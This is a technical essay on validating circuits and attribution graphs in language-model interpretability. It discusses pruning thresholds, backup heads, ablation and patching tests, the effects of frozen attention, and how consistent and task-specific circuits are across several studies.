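Results at one threshold don't show how the graph changes at others. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four thresholds. The last column gives the share of the nodes' input that comes from known features and tokens, weighted by influence.

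| Threshold | Nodes | Input explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 55 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 137 | 83% |
| 0.95 | 236 | 87% |

Going from 27 to 55 nodes adds 12 points, while the last step adds 99 nodes and only 4 points. Where the curve is steep, a slightly looser threshold would recover a lot. A sudden jump at a large node count would suggest that a group of nodes works only when all of them are present.

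A flat curve is harder to interpret, because a second copy of a mechanism adds nothing to a circuit that already has the first. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive that if any one of several edges is enough to activate a node, the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness keeps just one of them. Pruning for size and faithfulness therefore favours deleting backups, even when the scores are exact.

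### Ablate the circuit and look for backups

If the model still does the task without the circuit, the circuit is incomplete. If the model fails, the circuit may contain the mechanism, or the ablation may have destroyed something that every task needs. Two controls help separate these cases: ablating a random set of the same size, and ablating the circuit of an unrelated task.

Backup paths are the best-documented reason for an incomplete circuit. Gong, Lu and colleagues studied them in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) on name prediction in GPT-2 small, where three heads normally copy the right name to the output. Removing those heads only lowered the right name's lead over the other name from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensated for most of the loss by nearly tripling their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

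A toy formula shows how a backup can escape the usual scores. Suppose the metric is

$$m = A + (1 - A)\,B,$$

and both $A$ and $B$ equal 1 in the intact model. Setting either one to 0 leaves $m$ at 1, and both gradients are zero. Only setting both to 0 changes $m$. Activation patching and AtP would therefore give $B$ the same score as a node that does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that this can happen with any score that uses only a node's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model.

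To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues remove the known part of the circuit, measure every other head's ablation effect again, and rank the heads by how much the effect has grown. This takes two forward passes per head and prompt, plus two shared ones. The ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score computed on the intact model, AtP\* with GradDrop, reached 0.665. When they instead removed random sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC of their ranking fell to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much the model's performance drops.

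Ranking by the difference between AtP\* scores before and after the removal did almost as well, at 0.938. Gong and colleagues tested only attention heads, but gradient scores don't need a separate run for each node, so the same comparison should be computationally feasible for finer graphs with neurons as nodes.

Adding the eight highest-ranked heads to the circuit made its response to losing the three main heads more like the full model's. The mismatch fell from 0.47 to 0.24, whereas adding eight random heads resulted in a mismatch of 0.50. But the method needs a known set of main nodes to remove, and it was less precise on other mechanisms. Across twelve tests with four kinds of attention head, the correlation between the ranking and measured repair was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12.

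### Patch some of the discarded nodes

A small random sample of discarded nodes can easily miss the important ones. If a threshold cuts 36,000 neurons and 50 of them matter, a sample of 1,000 contains between one and two of the 50 on average, and about a quarter of such samples contain none. It makes sense to sample more heavily just below the cutoff and in the early layers, where AtP tends to underestimate effects.

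Testing every discarded node separately would still miss effects that many nodes share. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) patched cross-layer transcoder features one at a time and found that most had no effect. On average, only about 185 features had a nonzero effect in Gemma-2-2B, and about 255 in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper attributes this to redundancy between features. In such a graph, nearly any sample of discarded features would pass a one-at-a-time test, whether or not the features matter as a group.

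Patching groups gives more information. Patching everything outside the circuit, the largest group, measures faithfulness. Patching a smaller group, such as all the discarded neurons in one layer, can show where a loss of faithfulness comes from.

The choice of replacement value also matters, because a circuit may work when the discarded nodes are set to their average values and fail when they are set to others. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a stricter test, which takes all inputs within a set distance of the original and checks the full range of activations they could produce in the discarded parts. The circuit passes only if no values in that range change its output by more than a fixed tolerance. The test covers more values than any finite sample of patches, but only for inputs near the original.

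### Score the graph again with another method

Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG, a version of integrated gradients, with RelP on the same models and tasks. The two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The overlap between two circuits is the number of nodes they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an overlap of 0.23 with components as nodes and 0.16 with neurons. Two component circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the scoring method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

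Part of the disagreement comes from the setup. EAP-IG lets attention patterns change, while RelP holds them fixed, and Li and Subramani computed RelP's coefficients on the corrupted input only. The comparison therefore shows how much a circuit depends on the method, but not which circuit is more accurate.

Nodes that appear in both circuits are safer to interpret. Nodes missing from both may still matter, because two gradient methods can both miss the same node, such as a dormant backup. A second method is more useful if it fails in different places. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest scoring edges in both patching directions, because denoising finds the redundant edges that ordinary patching misses. Edges that matter in both directions have additive effects.

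This roughly doubles the scoring compute. It also requires equally strict cutoffs in both directions, because otherwise some edges with additive effects end up in the wrong group.

Most evidence on how much circuits vary comes from component graphs. Makou and colleagues say it is still an open question whether feature circuits are equally non-unique.

### Perturb a kept node

If an attribution graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a token, then suppressing A should weaken B, C and the token's logit. Ameisen and colleagues tested such predictions on 20 prompts. They ablated each graph's features one at a time and measured how much the activations of later features changed relative to their original values. One feature's influence on another, as computed from the graph, had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured change. In the three examples they plotted,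 few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

A Spearman correlation of 0.72 means that the graph ranks the effects fairly well, though it may not predict their size. The test uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the graph predicts their direction.

#### Why some predictions can hardly fail

Steering experiments agree with the graph partly because of how the test is built. Changing A changes what A writes to the residual stream. With attention frozen, that change reaches B through the same fixed linear steps that define the edge from A to B. Ameisen and colleagues write that steering experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm such direct edges. Confirmation is certain when the intervention ends at the layer where B reads its input.

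The effects on C and on the output are a real test of the graph because they depend on how the original model's MLP blocks respond to the change. The 0.72 correlation pools all later features, so it probably overstates how well the graph predicts the effects it could have gotten wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues' tests of particular mechanisms were also lenient. They usually perturbed several features at once, tried several ranges of layers, and reported the range with the largest effect. They often had to push features below zero to change the output. In the graph for one acronym, setting the "say _A" feature alone to −1 times its normal activation had only a minor effect on the answer; a clear effect required −5 times. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely. If so, parts of the mechanisms lie outside the features they perturbed.

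#### Agreement falls over several layers

Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the original model and the linearised model behind the graph respond to the same perturbation. One layer after the perturbation, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so most of the error at that layer is in the direction of the change rather than its size.

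Over more layers, the direction gradually became less accurate, and the size could be badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the linearised model doesn't recompute the normalisation factors. Per-layer transcoders matched the direction about as well, so the problem isn't specific to cross-layer features.

Both models had frozen attention patterns in this comparison. The gap could be larger if attention were free to change in the original model. For now, a link that spans a few layers deserves more trust than a long chain of features.

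### What tends to disappear

The table separates the losses that experiments have documented from those that remain inferences.

| What disappears | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Backup paths | Intact-model scores rank the backup heads of GPT-2 small poorly | Neuron and feature circuits lose backups just as often |
| Weak effects spread over many units | Most single cross-layer features have no effect when patched alone | A large share of a typical mechanism falls below the cutoff |
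| Inhibition | Graphs omit features that other features have switched off | The omission matters for many behaviours |
| Reasons for attention | Graphs for two simple prompts skip the step that decides the answer | "National" in the acronym example acts mainly through attention |

#### Where attention looks

In the acronym example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters. "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it contributes mainly by shaping attention patterns, which their method holds fixed.

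This explanation is plausible but untested. The prompt already contains the "N", so the model doesn't need "National" to supply a letter, but it must work out that the next letter comes from "Digital". It could do this by comparing "N" with "National". Alternatively, "National" may matter very little once its letter is in the prompt. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could replace the activations for "National" with those of another word, once with attention frozen and once with attention free to change. An effect that appears only in the second run would support the attention hypothesis. The published perturbation tests can't settle this because they also freeze attention.

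Other examples show more clearly that frozen attention hides something important. When a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but not to the "Aunt" before it. It is less informative here than earlier research on small attention-only models, which explained such predictions by an attention head that attends to the token after the previous "Aunt".

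A multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended shows the same problem. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945, the option labelled B, as correct. Ameisen and colleagues looked further and found three features that seem to respond to correct answers, and interventions showed that these features are crucial. The explanation of how they direct attention to the right option is still a hypothesis.

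Using neurons as nodes doesn't solve this, because RelP freezes attention too. A component graph is coarser, but if it has separate query, key and value edges, it can show part of the mechanism that many finer graphs leave out. For example, it can show that the S-Inhibition heads in the name-prediction circuit act on the queries of later heads.

One obstacle is the number of possible causes of an attention score. The score depends on the product of a query and a key, so its causes are pairs of features, one at each position. With 100 active features per position, a head has up to 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and a 15-token prompt has 120 position pairs, so the total is up to about 170 million feature pairs.

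Researchers have made some progress in explaining attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains them through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the query-key space into a few interpretable parts. A head attends strongly where the query and key align in these parts.

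Freezing attention is still common, though. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) treats attention as constant when it builds its graphs, and so do Mazur and colleagues in their work on image generators. They call explaining the attention probabilities a separate, harder problem.

#### Features that never become active

Inhibition can disappear because a node's positive and negative effects cancel in its score. It can also disappear before scoring. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from its default inputs and −4 from a feature for a famous name. Its preactivation is −1, so the feature stays at zero, and a graph of active features omits both the feature and the inhibition that kept it off.

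Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known people suppress features for declining to answer. They found it by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. Scoring methods that use pairs of inputs can detect these features because the features' values differ between the inputs. A graph of a single prompt can't show the features that are inactive on that prompt unless the researcher already suspects which ones to add.

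### A negative result in GPT-2 small

The tests so far check whether nodes and edges have the effects the graph assigns to them. A graph could pass all of them and still explain nothing. In a post on the forum LessWrong, David describes an attempt to explain how GPT-2 small chooses its next token, using the method of Marks and colleagues. The project scored SAE features by activation times gradient and kept the highest-scoring ones in each part of the model, then computed the edges between them.

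David checked whether the highest-scoring feature for each of five prompts promoted the model's most likely next token.

| Prompt | Model's top token | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ) | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | Jordan | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | Again | Capitalised transition words |
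| To be or not to be, that is the | question | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | hello | Code |

By David's count, the top feature correctly predicted the next token for only the first and fourth prompts, and even there the edges into the feature didn't help explain the answer. For each of these prompts, the three strongest sources were two features with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. Two of the three were the same for both prompts. David argues that if the last node before the output doesn't explain the answer, the rest of the graph can't either.

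The argument is too strict in one respect, because several features can determine a token together, and each may only narrow the options. In Ameisen and colleagues' Michael Jordan graph, one group of features promotes sports in general and another promotes basketball. A feature for surnames of people named Michael could similarly help select "Jordan", while another feature supplies the basketball context.

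The choice of metric could also have favoured generic features. The project used the gradient of the loss on one prompt, without a contrasting input. A feature that makes any surname more likely reduces that loss even if it doesn't help the model choose between surnames. Marks and colleagues used paired inputs for their agreement circuits, which removes features that have the same value on both inputs.

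Five prompts are too few to estimate how often the method fails. The post is undated, but it describes an old project and mentions Anthropic's 2025 work as fairly recent. The project used separate SAEs for each part of a small, old model, so its results are weak evidence about newer dictionaries.

David concludes that features need to span layers, and credits cross-layer transcoders with working explanations, such as the one for two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The experiment doesn't show that spanning layers made the difference, because Anthropic's method also used a different kind of dictionary, a much more capable model and groups of features assembled by hand. In Anthropic's comparison on one prompt, known features and tokens supplied 80% of the influence-weighted input with cross-layer transcoders and 78% with per-layer ones. The cross-layer graph was much better only on the stricter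 measure, which counts influence traced all the way back to the prompt.

The complaint about edges is harder to dismiss. David reports that ablating a readable chain of features had sensible effects on the output, so some nodes were meaningful, but the graph didn't show why the model activated them. Neither an interpretability rating for single features nor a faithfulness score would reveal this problem.

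### Consistency and specificity

A circuit for a task should also recur across examples and differ from circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani tested both properties on addition, Boolean logic, name prediction, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. Their five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B.

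For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10% of nodes. The task circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of these single-example circuits. They then took three measurements, the last two on 200 new examples:

- **Reuse** is the average share of a single-example circuit that belongs to the task circuit.
- **Necessity** is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the task circuit instead of a random set with the same size and mix of node types, as a share of normal accuracy.
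- **The specificity gap** is the accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other five circuits.

| Nodes | Scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

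Component circuits recur but aren't specific. Using neurons as nodes makes the circuits specific, but they then rarely recur. The necessity column doesn't show this trade-off because the EAP-IG circuits score about the same with either kind of node. The results were similar when Li and Subramani set ablated nodes to their average values instead of zero.

The size of the circuits explains part of the result in the Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so each example's circuit contains 24. On average, at least 20 of the components EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 of these, so circuits for different tasks couldn't differ much. But this can't explain the whole result, because in Llama 3.2 3B more than half of the nodes in each example's circuit were attention heads, and the specificity gap was still about zero.

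#### Features in Gemma 2 2B

Li and Subramani tested whether dictionary features combine the advantages of components and neurons, using SAE features in one model, Gemma 2 2B. Reuse averaged 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with 91–100% on every task for components. Most of the difference between features and neurons comes from the addition task, without which the averages are about 13% and 10%. The specificity gaps were nearly equal, at 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Larger dictionaries didn't raise reuse on the three tasks tested.

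The feature circuits had about a tenth as many nodes as the neuron circuits (226 against 2,242 on average) and were about as necessary. Much of this difference in size comes from the selection rule. Li and Subramani kept 10% of the roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features with a nonzero score in each example, but 10% of all the neurons, of which there are about 24,000. The comparison shows that a few hundred features are enough for these effects, but it doesn't show that the neuron circuits need to be ten times larger.

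Li and Subramani also left the SAE errors in place when they ablated features. The dictionaries left up to 53% of the variance unexplained at one layer, so information about a task could survive in the errors. The study didn't include cross-layer transcoders or models with more than 4 billion parameters.

#### What finer nodes fixed

Finer nodes fixed the circuits' lack of task specificity by separating computations that share an MLP block. Ablating a task's neuron or feature circuit damages that task much more than ablating another task's circuit does. Finer nodes didn't produce a stable list of nodes for each task, and they don't restore backup mechanisms or explain attention.

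A model may need different neurons to add 47 and 63 than to add 12 and 30, so low reuse isn't always a fault. A circuit that keeps only the common nodes can lose the ones that determine the answer.

Name prediction seems to be such a case. In Gemma 2 2B, 256 features appeared in at least half of the single-example circuits, and ablating them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own circuit lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which made the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. The single-example circuits are at least four times as large as the shared set, so part of the drop could come from ablating more features, whatever their role.

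A researcher can check whether averaging removed a mechanism by reusing the existing scores for each example. If ablating the task circuit has little effect but ablating the single-example circuits has a large one, averaging may have removed the mechanism before the threshold was applied. Ablating random sets of the same size would show how much of the drop is general damage.
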